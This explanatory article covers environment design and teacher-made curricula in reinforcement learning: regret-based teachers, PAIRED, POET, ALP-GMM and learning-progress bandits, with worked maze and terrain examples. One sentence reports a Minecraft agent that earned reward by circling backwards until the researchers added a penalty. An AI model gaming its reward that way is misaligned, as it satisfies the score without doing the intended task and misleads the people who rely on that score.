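# Environment design and teacher-made curricula in reinforcement learning as ways to generate challenging scenarios

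## Agents, levels and the programs that choose them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, usually a simulation. It receives numerical rewards that depend on what happens there. What the agent learns depends on where it trains, so an agent trained in only one maze may learn the route through that maze but little that helps in another. Developers can widen the training by building many environments by hand, which is slow and tends to miss cases, or by randomising them. They can also have a second program select or build the situations the agent faces and adapt them to its current abilities. Testers can use the same kind of program to look for situations in which a trained agent fails.

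### Policies, rewards and returns

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained agents in mazes on a 15-by-15 grid with a wall around the edge, which leaves 169 tiles free. The agent starts on one tile and has to reach a goal on another. At each step it receives an observation, which here consists of a 5-by-5 patch of tiles and the direction it is facing, and then takes an action, such as turning or moving forward.

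An agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that maps what it has observed so far to an action or to a probability for each possible action. In the maze experiments, the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights. An episode is one attempt at the maze, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps.

The agent receives no reward until it reaches the goal. It then receives 1 − 0.9 × (M/T), where M is the step on which it arrives and T is the maximum number of steps in an episode. With a limit of 250 steps, the reward is 0.82 for arriving on step 50 and 0.1 for arriving on the last step.

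The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with a discount on reward that comes late:

U(π) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. At the value that Dennis and colleagues used, 0.995, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 61% of its size. Chance can enter through the policy or through the environment, so learning algorithms adjust the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average over many episodes. (The maze examples below leave the discount out.)

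### An environment with parts left open

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of the possible states of the environment, the actions, the observations and three functions. The first function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The second gives the observation the agent receives in each state, and the third gives the reward.

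Dennis and colleagues extended this description so that a developer can leave parts of it open. Their underspecified POMDP adds a set Θ of possible settings for the environment's free parameters. In the maze, these are the start, the goal and the positions of up to 50 walls. Fixing them all gives an ordinary POMDP, which researchers often call a level, as in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025). Even this small grid allows well over 10⁴⁰ levels, so no agent can train on all of them. The parameters may also vary within an episode. In a simulated robot, they might be extra forces on the joints at every time step, and a level is then the whole sequence of forces.

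Unsupervised environment design (UED) is the problem of turning an underspecified environment into a distribution of levels that suits the agent's current policy. Dennis and colleagues define a solution as a function from policies to probability distributions over settings of the environment's free parameters, Θ. "Unsupervised" means that no person picks the individual levels, although a person still picks Θ. The agent can only train on levels that Θ allows, so it will never practise on a locked door if the free parameters don't include one.

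### The loop between teacher and student

The program that chooses the levels is the teacher, and an agent in training is its student. In each round, the teacher proposes a level. In the maze, it places the student, then the goal, and then makes 50 wall placements, which have no effect on tiles that are already occupied. The student plays one or more episodes on the level. The teacher receives a score based on the results, and a learning algorithm updates the student towards higher return. If the teacher also learns, a second update moves it towards higher scores.

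Teachers differ mainly in how they score levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes the loop as a game in which the student maximises its return and the teacher maximises its own utility function. If the utility is the same for every level, the loop reduces to domain randomisation, which draws training levels at random from a fixed distribution, whatever the student can do. If the utility depends on the student's results, the loop produces a curriculum, in which the distribution of training levels changes as the student learns. A teacher whose utility rises when the student does badly is an adversary.

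### Three rules for choosing under ignorance

The designer of the score must favour some levels over others without knowing which ones the agent will meet later. Decision theorists studied this problem in the mid-twentieth century as "decisions under ignorance". They used a table with a row for each option, a column for each possible state of the world and a payoff in each cell, and asked which row a person should choose when nobody can put probabilities on the columns. In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) compared the competing rules for choosing a row by the axioms, or general conditions, that each rule meets or breaks. Dennis and colleagues put policies in the rows, levels in the columns and returns in the cells, and found that three of the classical rules match three kinds of teacher.

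The principle of insufficient reason goes back to Laplace in 1774. Under it, a decision-maker who has no reason to think one state more likely than another treats them all as equally likely and chooses the option with the highest average payoff. The corresponding teacher draws levels uniformly at random, which is the simplest form of domain randomisation.

Abraham Wald proposed the maximin rule for statistical decisions, which is to choose the option whose worst payoff is highest. A teacher that follows this rule looks for the level on which the student's return is lowest.

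Leonard Savage put forward minimax regret in 1951. Regret is the shortfall from the best that anyone could have done in the same situation. For a policy π on a level θ,

Regret(π, θ) = max over all policies π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)

where U(π, θ) is the return of π on that level. The rule takes the policy whose largest regret over all levels is smallest, and its teacher looks for the level on which the student's regret is largest.

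A regret-maximising teacher can lead a student to the minimax regret policy even though the student only tries to raise its own return. The best possible return depends only on the level, so when the student gains 0.1 on a level, its regret there falls by 0.1. The student is therefore lowering the same regret that the teacher is trying to raise. At an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing alone, the student's largest regret is as small as it can be. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training two learning programs against each other does not always reach an equilibrium.

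Three levels show how differently the teachers behave. In this example, the agent can cross open floor but cannot find its way around a wall, and it has a limit of 250 steps.

| Level | Agent's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor, goal 10 steps away | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Goal behind a wall, 50 steps by the shortest route | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Goal walled in on every side | 0 | 0 | 0 |

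A random teacher proposes each level a third of the time. For a return-minimising teacher, the second and third levels tie at first. If the agent then learns to walk around the wall, the teacher prefers the third level, where the goal is sealed off, so the agent's return is 0 whatever it does and there is nothing to learn. Jaques and Dennis (2021), in *PAIRED*, show an example from practice, a maze from a return-minimising adversary in which no route leads to the goal. A regret-maximising teacher proposes the second level until the agent has learned it, then has to find another on which the agent does worse than the best possible policy. It has no incentive to propose the sealed maze, where even the best possible policy fails and regret is therefore always zero. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a level mastered once regret on it is zero, which oddly means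 that every agent has mastered every impossible level from the start.

With more than three levels, random choice has a different problem, which is that useful levels may be rare. Jaques and Dennis trained an agent on mazes with randomly scattered obstacles, then tested it in a simple four-room layout, where it did not find the goal. Random scattering can produce such rooms but rarely does, so the agent had too little practice with long walls. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues studied a harder case, in which both the instruction and the level vary. Many random pairs are impossible, such as an instruction to open the red door in a level without doors. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost none of the test problems, while agents whose teachers selected for estimated regret did far better. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues accept that random choice can work where most of the sampled problems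 are solvable.

### What minimax regret guarantees

Dennis and colleagues use two payoff tables to show further differences between the rules. In the first, policy A returns 0 on both of two levels, and policy B returns 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin selects A, which succeeds on neither level, because its worst case of 0 is better than B's −1. A's largest regret is 100 and B's is 1, so minimax regret selects B.

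The second table shows a weakness of averaging. Policy A returns 75 on each of five levels, and 75 counts as a success. Each of five rival policies returns 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four. Under equal weights, A averages 75 and each rival averages 80, so the rule of insufficient reason picks a policy that fails on one level. No other fixed weighting helps, because at least one rival always averages 80 or more. Minimax regret picks A, whose largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each rival. This result holds only if the choice is limited to single policies. An agent that chose among the five rivals at random would expect 80 on every level, so its regret would be 20, which is lower than A's.

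These tables rest on a theorem. It assumes that every outcome is either a success or a failure, and that returns within each class differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. It also assumes that some policy succeeds on every solvable level, meaning every level on which success is possible. Under these assumptions, any policy that minimises the largest regret also succeeds on every solvable level. This is because failing on a solvable level gives a regret of at least the gap, while the policy assumed to exist has a regret below the gap on every level.

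*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still cites this guarantee as the case for regret, with the proviso that the rewards meet the conditions. The maze reward given earlier does not meet them. A success can earn anything from 0.1 to nearly 1, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. A policy could therefore fail a very long maze with little added regret and make up for it by being quicker in other mazes. The theorem gives a reason to expect good behaviour from regret, but it does not guarantee that behaviour in mazes with this reward.

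The guarantee also depends on the true best return, which is rarely known outside small examples, so practical teachers use estimates. PAIRED, by Dennis and colleagues, estimates regret by comparing the student with a second agent. Other teachers replace regret with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on a level.

### How the list of options affects the rules

The rules have older problems that also apply to teachers. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives a case in which one option yields 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, while another yields 1 and 7. With equal weights, the first option wins with an average of 5 to the second's 4. If the second state is split into two duplicates and all three states are weighted equally, the averages become 4 and 5, so the second option wins even though the options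 haven't changed.

For mazes, "random levels" is an incomplete instruction, because Laplace's principle can reasonably be applied in more than one way. A developer who draws the number of walls evenly from 0 to 50 and then places them at random gets many nearly empty mazes. One who gives every distinct maze the same chance gets mostly crowded ones, over half of them with exactly 50 walls, because there are far more ways to place 50 walls than 5.

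Duplicating a column, or level, doesn't affect maximin or minimax regret, because it changes neither a policy's worst return nor its largest regret. But minimax regret does depend on which rows, or policies, are listed, as Gustafsson also notes. Suppose policy X returns 4 and 8 on two levels, and policy Y returns 7 and 4. Their largest regrets are 3 and 4, so minimax regret selects X. If we add a policy Z that returns 10 and 0, the best possible return on the first level rises to 10. The largest regrets are then 6 for X, 4 for Y and 8 for Z, so minimax regret selects Y. If a teacher estimates regret by comparison with another agent, the choice of that agent can therefore change which levels look worth proposing.

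Dennis and colleagues also prove that rules other than these three have matching teachers. One policy totally dominates another if its worst return on any level is higher than the other's best. In a finite environment, a ranking of deterministic policies has a matching teacher if it never puts a totally dominated policy above the one that dominates it, and if it ranks policies as equal when they are all certain to get the same return. The teacher assigns levels to each policy, and ordering the policies by their expected return on those levels reproduces the ranking. The proof shows that such a teacher exists, but it does not help find one by training.

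### Two purposes

People build programs that choose levels either to train a more capable agent or to find an agent's failures. In the first case, the agent learns from the levels, and developers usually judge it by zero-shot transfer, its performance on new levels without further training. In the second case, the tester holds the agent fixed while the program searches for levels on which it fails. The output is a failure that someone can replay and examine.

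Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), uses regret to choose scenarios both for agents in training and for a finished one. MAESTRO trains agents for laser tag and car racing against a population of opponents. It stores high-regret levels for each opponent and trains the student on them. MADRID tests TiZero, a finished program that plays a football video game, without changing it. It makes small changes to situations on the pitch, sorts them into 160 cells by the position of the ball, and keeps the ones on which TiZero's estimated regret is highest.

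## Terrain for simulated walkers: teachers that follow learning progress, and POET

An agent's own scores are easier to obtain than the estimates that regret requires. If the scores on a task have been rising, more practice on it will probably raise them further. Several teachers built to make agents more capable use little besides these scores. Two of the programs below, ALP-GMM and POET, share a test in which a simulated two-legged robot has to cross rough ground without falling.

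### The slope of the learning curve as a reward

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, gave the teacher a fixed list of tasks, ending with the one the student should master. At each step the teacher picks a task and the student trains on it for a while. The teacher then receives only the student's score on that task.

Scores on the final task can't guide the teacher at the start, because a beginner fails it whatever it has practised. The teacher's reward is therefore progress on any task:

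r = score now − score the last time the student practised the same task

Over a whole run, the rewards for one task add up to its last score minus its first, because the scores in between cancel. The teacher that collects the most reward therefore ends with the highest total score across all tasks. Matiisen and colleagues assume that this also helps with the final task, because that task contains elements of the earlier ones.

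A teacher trained by ordinary reinforcement learning would need to see many students through the whole course, and the aim is to train one student once. Matiisen and colleagues instead treat the choice of task as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown and shifting payouts, who has to divide the coins between the machine that has paid best and trials of the others. The teacher keeps a running estimate Q of the progress on each task and updates it after each round of practice:

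Q ← αr + (1 − α)Q

In the simplest version, the teacher usually picks the task whose Q has the largest absolute value, but occasionally picks one at random. In the arithmetic experiments, α was 0.1 and the teacher picked at random 10% of the time.

Suppose the tasks are mazes with one, two or four rooms, and the score is the share of attempts that succeed. The student has nearly mastered the one-room mazes, is halfway through learning the two-room mazes, and has never solved a four-room maze.

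| Step | Task practised | Score | r | Q, one room | Q, two rooms | Q, four rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 1 | Two rooms (largest Q) | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0 |
| 2 | One room (random pick) | 0.95 to 0.35 | −0.60 | −0.051 | 0.046 | 0 |
| 3 | One room (largest Q in size) | 0.35 to 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.021 | 0.046 | 0 |

Step 2 shows that the student has forgotten much of the one-room maze, because practice on two rooms changed the same network weights. If the teacher ranked tasks by signed Q, the one-room maze would now come last, behind even the four-room maze, where the student's performance has never changed. Ranking by absolute value puts the one-room maze first, so the student goes back to it. Matiisen and colleagues found that using the absolute value improved almost all versions of their teacher.

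The example also shows two limits of the method. After step 3 the teacher returns to two rooms while the one-room score is still only 0.60, because the recovery has cancelled part of the earlier loss in the running average. With three tasks and 10% random picks, the teacher randomly picks any given task only about once in 30 steps, so it can take some time to detect forgetting. Other versions of the teacher fit a line through the last several scores to get a steadier slope, or sample one stored reward per task and choose the task with the largest sample.

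In the arithmetic experiments, a network learned to add numbers of up to nine digits. The teacher beat both a uniform mix of tasks and the best hand-made curriculum from earlier work. When the lengths of the two numbers varied separately, the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat and the uniform mix did nearly as well. In the video game Minecraft, the tasks ranged from a single room to four rooms separated by lava and walls. A student trained only on the last task made no progress, a uniform mix was slow, and the teacher roughly matched a schedule the researchers had tuned by hand.

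These results are averages over three runs. In Minecraft, the student could earn almost the full reward in the first room by circling backwards. Matiisen and colleagues added a penalty for moving backwards, which usually helped, and discarded some runs that still failed. The Minecraft curves therefore show how fast the student learns when training works, but give little information about how often it works.

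The slope on one task also doesn't measure how practice on that task affects the others. Diaz, Paull and Tacchetti (2024), in *Rethinking Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning through the Cooperative Mechanics of Experience*, treat the student's experiences as players in a cooperative game and estimate how much each contributes to the joint result. They build the curriculum in proportion to those values and report that this works even where the 2017 method struggles.

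### Goals that the student reaches some of the time

A fixed list of tasks doesn't work when tasks vary continuously, such as when a robot has to reach any point on a floor. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a neural network to propose these points as goals. The student gets a reward of 1 if it comes close enough to the goal in time and 0 otherwise, so its expected return on a goal is its probability of success.

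Goals of intermediate difficulty are those that the current student reaches between 10% and 90% of the time. The student gets too little reward to learn from harder goals and has little left to learn from easier ones. The goals in this range are exactly those with a learnability, p(1 − p), of at least 0.09 out of a possible 0.25. In the experiments, any lower limit up to 25% and any upper limit of 75% or more gave essentially the same result.

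In each round, the student practises a batch of goals and the program labels each goal as inside or outside the range. One network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two groups apart. A second, the generator, learns to turn random numbers into goals that the discriminator classifies as inside the range. Two thirds of the next batch comes from the generator and one third from a store of old goals, again to prevent forgetting. An untrained generator would produce mostly unreachable points, so the first goals are places that the untrained student reaches by accident.

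The main test used a simulated four-legged "ant" in an open space and in a U-shaped corridor. The ant learned to reach the whole area faster with this teacher than with uniformly drawn goals or two earlier methods for choosing goals. Only about 20% of the generated goals fell inside the range, but the labels still helped, since a generator trained on every attempted goal did worse. A far less efficient procedure, which drew reachable goals at random and kept only those inside the range, was only slightly better.

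However, a task of intermediate difficulty doesn't necessarily teach the student anything. If the task depends on luck, the student may win half the time no matter how long it practices. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, object that a teacher that selects goals of intermediate difficulty can get stuck on those where the student's competence has stalled within the intermediate range. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, likewise notes that measures of intermediate difficulty are sensitive to randomness in the environment. Florensa and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that some policy can reliably reach any goal that is reachable at all.

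### ALP-GMM: mapping progress over terrain

Portelas and colleagues wanted a teacher that follows learning progress and can also handle continuous settings. Their main test, Stump Tracks, has two such settings, the average height of the stumps on the walker's path and the distance between them. Individual heights vary randomly around the average, so each pair of settings defines a family of levels, and the walker never sees the same track twice.

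The teacher never tries exactly the same settings twice either, so it has no earlier score to subtract. Instead it finds the nearest settings in its records and takes the size of the difference between the two returns:

ALP = |r_new − r_old|

In the name ALP-GMM, ALP stands for absolute learning progress and GMM for Gaussian mixture model, which describes a scatter of points as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The teacher begins with 250 random tracks and fits clouds to their settings and ALP values together, so that each cloud covers a region of terrain with a typical rate of progress. It tries between two and ten clouds and keeps the number that best balances accuracy against simplicity. For the next 250 tracks, it draws 20% at random from the whole range. For the rest, it picks clouds in proportion to their average progress and draws settings from them. It then refits the clouds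 to the latest 250 tracks. The search for nearest settings still covers the whole history, so a skill lost long ago shows up as a large difference.

Portelas and colleagues tested the walker on 50 pairs of settings spread evenly over the range, and counted a pair as passed if the walker's return was above 230. After 20 million training steps, the standard two-legged walker passed 39.6% when trained with ALP-GMM and 18.2% when trained on random tracks, averaged over 32 runs. Two older teachers based on learning progress reached 32.1% and 33.3%.

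They also wrote a curriculum by hand, in which a window slides from easy tracks towards hard ones whenever the walker's recent average passes 230. This curriculum led for the first 10 million steps and then fell back. The window had ended up on tracks that the walker couldn't master, and the walker forgot the easier ones.

The ranking changed with the walker's body. Most of the tracks are impossible for a walker with legs half as long. For that walker, the hand-made curriculum did best, with over 20% against 14.9% for ALP-GMM, because it starts with tracks the walker can cross. A larger four-legged walker learned nearly all the tracks from random practice. So on this test, the learning-progress teacher is most useful when a fair part of the terrain is learnable but random choice still wastes much of the practice. On a harder course, built from hexagons with 12 settings, two of which only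 changed colours, the four-legged walker reached 80% with ALP-GMM and 68% with the hand-made curriculum.

ALP is still partly open to the objection about luck. Suppose a level has a return of 0 or 1, and a student wins it with a fixed probability p that cannot improve. The absolute difference between the returns of two independent attempts averages 2p(1 − p), which is twice the level's learnability, so a level won half the time by chance has a steady average ALP of 0.5. The effect should be weaker for walkers, whose returns are less all-or-nothing. It is also weaker for the teacher in the three-task example, which averages gains and losses before taking the absolute value.

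### POET: a population of terrains and walkers

The teachers described so far each train one student. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) grows a population of terrains and gives each terrain its own walker. The walker earns reward for moving forward, with small deductions for tilting and motor effort, and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a terrain by reaching the far end with a total reward of at least 230.

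A run starts with one flat terrain and one untrained walker. When a walker scores 200 or more, POET may create child terrains by copying the walker's terrain and changing some of the numbers that describe it, for example by raising the limits on gap width by 0.4. It makes up to 512 children at a time, each with a copy of the parent's walker. POET discards a child as too hard if the copy scores below 50 and as too easy if it scores above 300.

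POET ranks the remaining children by novelty, which is the average distance between a terrain's numbers and those of its five nearest neighbours among all terrains admitted so far. Starting with the most novel, it tries the other walkers on each child and checks the limits again in case the terrain is too easy for one of them. It admits children until it reaches a quota. When the number of active terrains exceeds the maximum (20 in the main experiments), POET removes the oldest.

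Meanwhile, each walker trains on its own terrain using evolution strategies, a method that tries 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network and moves its weights towards those of the copies that scored well. From time to time, POET also tests each walker on all the other terrains, before and after one training step there. If the best of these candidates scores higher than a terrain's current walker, a copy of it replaces that walker.

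One such transfer improved the walker on flat ground, which had learned to shuffle along half-kneeling. That gait works well enough without obstacles, but at iteration 400 POET derived a child terrain with small stumps from the flat one, and the walker kept stumbling there. After several hundred more iterations, the walker on the child terrain had learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET copied it back to the flat terrain, where the upright gait eventually scored 349. The kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. A teacher that followed the learning curve on flat ground would have switched to another terrain once the curve levelled off.

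### Comparisons with direct training and hand-made curricula

Wang and colleagues took terrains that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on them from scratch with the same learning algorithm. The best of five attempts on each terrain scored 17.9 on one with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough hills and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The walkers had learned to move forward to the first serious obstacle and stand still, which avoids the penalty for falling.

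A stronger comparison used a curriculum that began with flat ground and made the obstacles harder step by step until they matched the target, moving on each time the walker scored 200. It was tested on 18 targets from three POET runs, grouped by difficulty, with five attempts at each. The curriculum often solved the easiest group but failed on the harder ones. Terrains in the hardest group had gaps at least twice as wide and ground at least 4.5 times as rough as the standard hard version of the course. POET itself solved none of the hardest group when Wang and colleagues switched off transfers.

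The comparison favours POET in two ways. All the targets are terrains that POET had already solved, so it could not lose. The curriculum was also allowed only as many training steps as POET had used along the target's own line of ancestors, including transfers, which left out the steps POET had used on branches that contributed nothing. The experiment shows that a simple path from easy to hard can miss skills that a branching search finds, but not that POET is the better way to reach a terrain picked in advance. Wang and colleagues write that POET cannot guarantee reaching one.

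### What Enhanced POET added

The original POET described terrains by a few numbers, such as stump height and gap width, and used the same numbers to judge novelty, so it could only make larger or smaller versions of obstacles its designers had thought of. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The landscapes start out flat or sloping and become more intricate as mutations add parts to the network.

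Such terrains need another measure of novelty. Enhanced POET runs every walker, past and present, on each terrain, caps very low and very high scores, and ranks the walkers by score. Two terrains are far apart if their rankings differ. For example, a walker that holds one leg up wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but it may come first among high stumps, so the stumps count as a new kind of challenge. On the original terrains, this measure needed 82% more computation than the hand-designed one to reach the same variety and difficulty, but it doesn't need a description of terrain features such as stumps.

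The rule for transferring walkers between terrains became stricter. In the original runs, about half of all attempts to replace a resident walker succeeded. Wang and colleagues now attribute this rate to many false positives, in which a visitor won by a lucky score, rather than to how much training on one terrain helped on another. A visitor now has to beat the best of the resident's last five scores both before and after a training step. Replacements fell from 50% to 22% of attempts, and the program reached the same difficulty with about 80% of the computation.

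To measure whether a run keeps producing anything new, they counted terrains that were neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers up to that point and that some walker later solved. With the original program, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. With the enhanced program, it was still rising at 60,000, though a little more slowly in the second half of the run.

They also repeated the comparison with other training methods on 15 terrains, drawn from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. This time, the hand-made curriculum stretched flat ground into the target terrain in steps of 2% of the target's height. Both this curriculum and direct training solved early terrains but did much worse than POET on the middle and late ones. The result also held for a second learning algorithm, so the failures were not specific to evolution strategies.

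### Generated environments as a route to general AI

Jeff Clune, one of the senior researchers on both versions of POET, sees this work as part of a larger project. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) contrasts what he calls the "manual AI approach" with an AI-generating algorithm, a program that itself learns how to produce general AI. Its three pillars would be learning the system's architecture, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the environments in which to learn, which is what POET attempts to do.

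Clune's main evidence is that Darwinian evolution, a simple process, produced human intelligence without anyone designing the parts or the lessons. He argues that an artificial version may be the fastest path to general AI, though he allows that the manual approach could get there first and considers both worth pursuing. The results with walkers add a reason to generate the environments as well as the learner. If nobody can predict that stumps will teach a robot to walk better on flat ground, people are unlikely to design the right curriculum for something far more complicated.

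Evolution shows that the process can work, but it took billions of years, and Wang and colleagues wonder whether even a small fraction of that is conceivable in computation. A run of the original POET used 256 processor cores for about 10 days, and a run of Enhanced POET used 750 cores for about 12 days, or some 216,000 core-hours. These runs trained networks with fewer than 3,000 weights to control walkers in a two-dimensional world. Neither paper offers a way to extrapolate from these figures to the computation that general intelligence would require.

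POET also depends more on human choices than the comparison with nature suggests. People decided that a terrain may reproduce once its walker scores 200, that a score below 50 means a terrain is too hard and one above 300 means it is too easy, and that 230 counts as solved. These thresholds depend on this walker's reward, so a developer who applies POET to another problem has to find new ones. The 10% and 90% limits of Florensa and colleagues carry over more easily, since a success rate means the same thing in every task. Enhanced POET removed the hand-designed measure of novelty but kept a filter for difficulty. People also chose the space of terrains. Wang and colleagues expect even the enhanced version to run out of obstacle courses eventually, and they blame the domain rather than the algorithm.

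Portelas and colleagues point out that POET evolves a population of walkers that each specialise in a single terrain, while their own teacher trains one walker for the whole range. A population of specialists is useful for seeing what is possible, but less useful to someone who needs one agent that can handle unfamiliar terrain. POET also has no equivalent of the minimax-regret guarantee, even in idealised form. Dennis and colleagues later modelled one of the baselines for PAIRED on POET.

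Wang and colleagues suggest that POET could also find important edge cases for self-driving cars, along with policies that handle them. But the difficulty filter would hinder the search for edge cases. It would reject a traffic scene in which the car crashes at once, because the car's score would be too low, even though a safety tester would want to keep that scene.

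## A maze builder rewarded for regret: PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues object that POET wastes computation building and testing many terrains that it then discards because their scores fall outside hand-set limits. Their teacher, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), measures difficulty by comparing two agents on the same level. If one solves a maze and the other doesn't, the maze must be solvable, and the agent that failed has something to learn from it.

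### Three learners and one score

PAIRED trains three neural networks together. The protagonist is the student, the agent the developer means to keep. The antagonist is a second agent with the same kind of network and the same task. The adversary is the teacher and builds the mazes. While building, it receives the whole grid, a count of its steps and 50 random numbers. The random numbers change with every maze so that the adversary doesn't always build the same one. All three networks learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps.

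Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary places the start, the goal and the walls.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in the finished maze, without seeing each other.
3. The program estimates the protagonist's regret from the returns.
4. PPO updates all three networks, with the estimated regret as the adversary's reward.

The estimate is

Regret ≈ (antagonist's best return) − (protagonist's mean return)

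Suppose the antagonist gets returns of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 over three episodes, and the protagonist gets 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The antagonist's best return is 0.8 and the protagonist's mean return is 0.3, so the adversary's reward is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the adversary seals off the goal, both agents get 0 in every episode and the adversary's reward is 0 − 0 = 0.

PAIRED uses the return from the antagonist's best episode to estimate the best possible return, which is unknown. Dennis and colleagues found that using the best of several episodes, rather than a single one, made the adversary's reward less noisy. In a maze, where only the agents' choices are random, this estimate can't exceed the best possible return, though a lucky episode could exceed it in an environment with more randomness. The estimate can still be much too low. If the antagonist hasn't learned to solve a solvable maze, the adversary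 gets a reward of 0, the same as for an impossible maze, so the antagonist's ability limits how hard the mazes can become.

In the published algorithm, the antagonist's reward is also the regret, and the protagonist's is its negative. Neither agent can affect the other's return, so each can improve its reward only by raising its own return. But the other agent's return varies from episode to episode, which adds noise to the reward. Subtracting that return at the end of an episode would also punish an agent for reaching the goal, so Dennis and colleagues spread the subtraction over the steps of the episode. Agents trained on the ordinary maze reward instead of regret learned to solve longer mazes, but the settings that worked best in the transfer tests used regret.

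### Why the adversary builds the easiest maze the protagonist fails

The maze reward, 1 − 0.9 × (M/T), is higher when an agent reaches the goal sooner, and this affects what the adversary builds. Suppose the protagonist fails two mazes that the antagonist solves by the shortest route, one in 50 steps and the other in 150, with a limit of 250. The antagonist gets 0.82 on the short maze and 0.46 on the long one. The protagonist gets 0 on both, so these are also the adversary's rewards, and the adversary gets more for building the short maze.

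Once the protagonist can solve the short maze in, say, 60 steps, its return there is about 0.78 and the regret falls to about 0.04. The long maze now gives the adversary a higher reward, so the adversary switches to it. Dennis and colleagues compare this to the "zone of proximal development", a term from educational psychology for tasks just beyond what a learner can do alone.

Without the bonus, every success would receive the same reward. Both mazes would then have equal regret while the protagonist failed them, so the adversary would gain nothing by starting with the short one. But the bonus also makes the maze reward violate the conditions of the success theorem, which guarantees that a minimax regret policy succeeds on every solvable level.

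### What the theorems assume

The success theorem describes the minimax regret policy but gives no method for finding it. A second theorem connects that policy to PAIRED. It assumes that the protagonist, antagonist and adversary are in a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can gain by changing strategy alone. It also assumes that the antagonist and adversary are jointly a best response to the protagonist, so even a coordinated change by the two could not raise the regret. Under these assumptions, the protagonist's policy minimizes the largest regret over all levels.

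The proof treats the antagonist and the adversary as a single player who chooses both a level and a way of playing it. This player gains what the protagonist loses, so the game is zero-sum. The protagonist's equilibrium strategy therefore minimises its worst-case loss, which here is regret.

The assumption about joint changes rules out a kind of deadlock. Suppose both agents can cross open floor but neither can get around a wall, and the adversary builds only open floors. If the adversary added a wall, both agents would fail and its reward would still be 0. The antagonist can't gain by learning about walls, because it never meets one. No one gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the protagonist can't solve most mazes. A joint change, in which the adversary builds walls and the antagonist learns to get around them, would raise the regret.

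Without that assumption, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that, at equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so regret measured against the antagonist can't be above zero on the levels the adversary chooses. If it were above zero on any other level, the adversary would choose that level instead. The result holds trivially in the deadlock, where both agents are equally poor, so it is useful only if the antagonist is good.

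Dennis and colleagues tried to strengthen the antagonist by giving the role to whichever agent in a group was currently performing best. One version used two agents and another used more. Both did better in the transfer tests than random mazes and a return-minimising adversary, but worse than the original, which has a fixed antagonist. Dennis and colleagues suspect that a changing antagonist can't coordinate with the adversary. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that coordination also has a drawback, because the adversary is supposed to test both agents fairly, but its reward gives it an incentive to help the antagonist.

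Neither result shows that training will reach an equilibrium, since the three networks keep changing in response to one another. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) criticises PAIRED and its successors because they guarantee good behaviour at an equilibrium but don't ensure that training reaches one. It rewrites the adversary's problem in a mathematically better-behaved form and proves that the resulting method converges. The proof covers teachers that maximise regret and teachers that minimise the student's return.

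### Results in mazes designed by people

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with three other teachers. The first placed the start, goal and walls at random. The second used the same adversary without the antagonist and rewarded it for lowering the protagonist's return. The third, their closest approximation to POET, used three return-minimising adversaries and three agents, and drew one of each for every episode.

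PAIRED's adversary began by building mazes with few walls and short routes, then gradually added walls and lengthened the routes. PAIRED's protagonists learned to solve longer mazes than the other agents did. Agents trained with either kind of return-minimising adversary did about as well as agents trained on random mazes.

The transfer tests used layouts that the agents had not trained on. For each teacher, Dennis and colleagues trained five agents from different random seeds and gave each agent ten trials per layout. Agents from every teacher did well on simple layouts with an unusual number of walls, although those trained by the return-minimising adversary lagged on the layout with 50 walls. The gap widened on layouts that people had designed to be hard, of which Labyrinth and Maze were the hardest.

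| Teacher | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Return-minimising adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Random levels | 0% | 0% |

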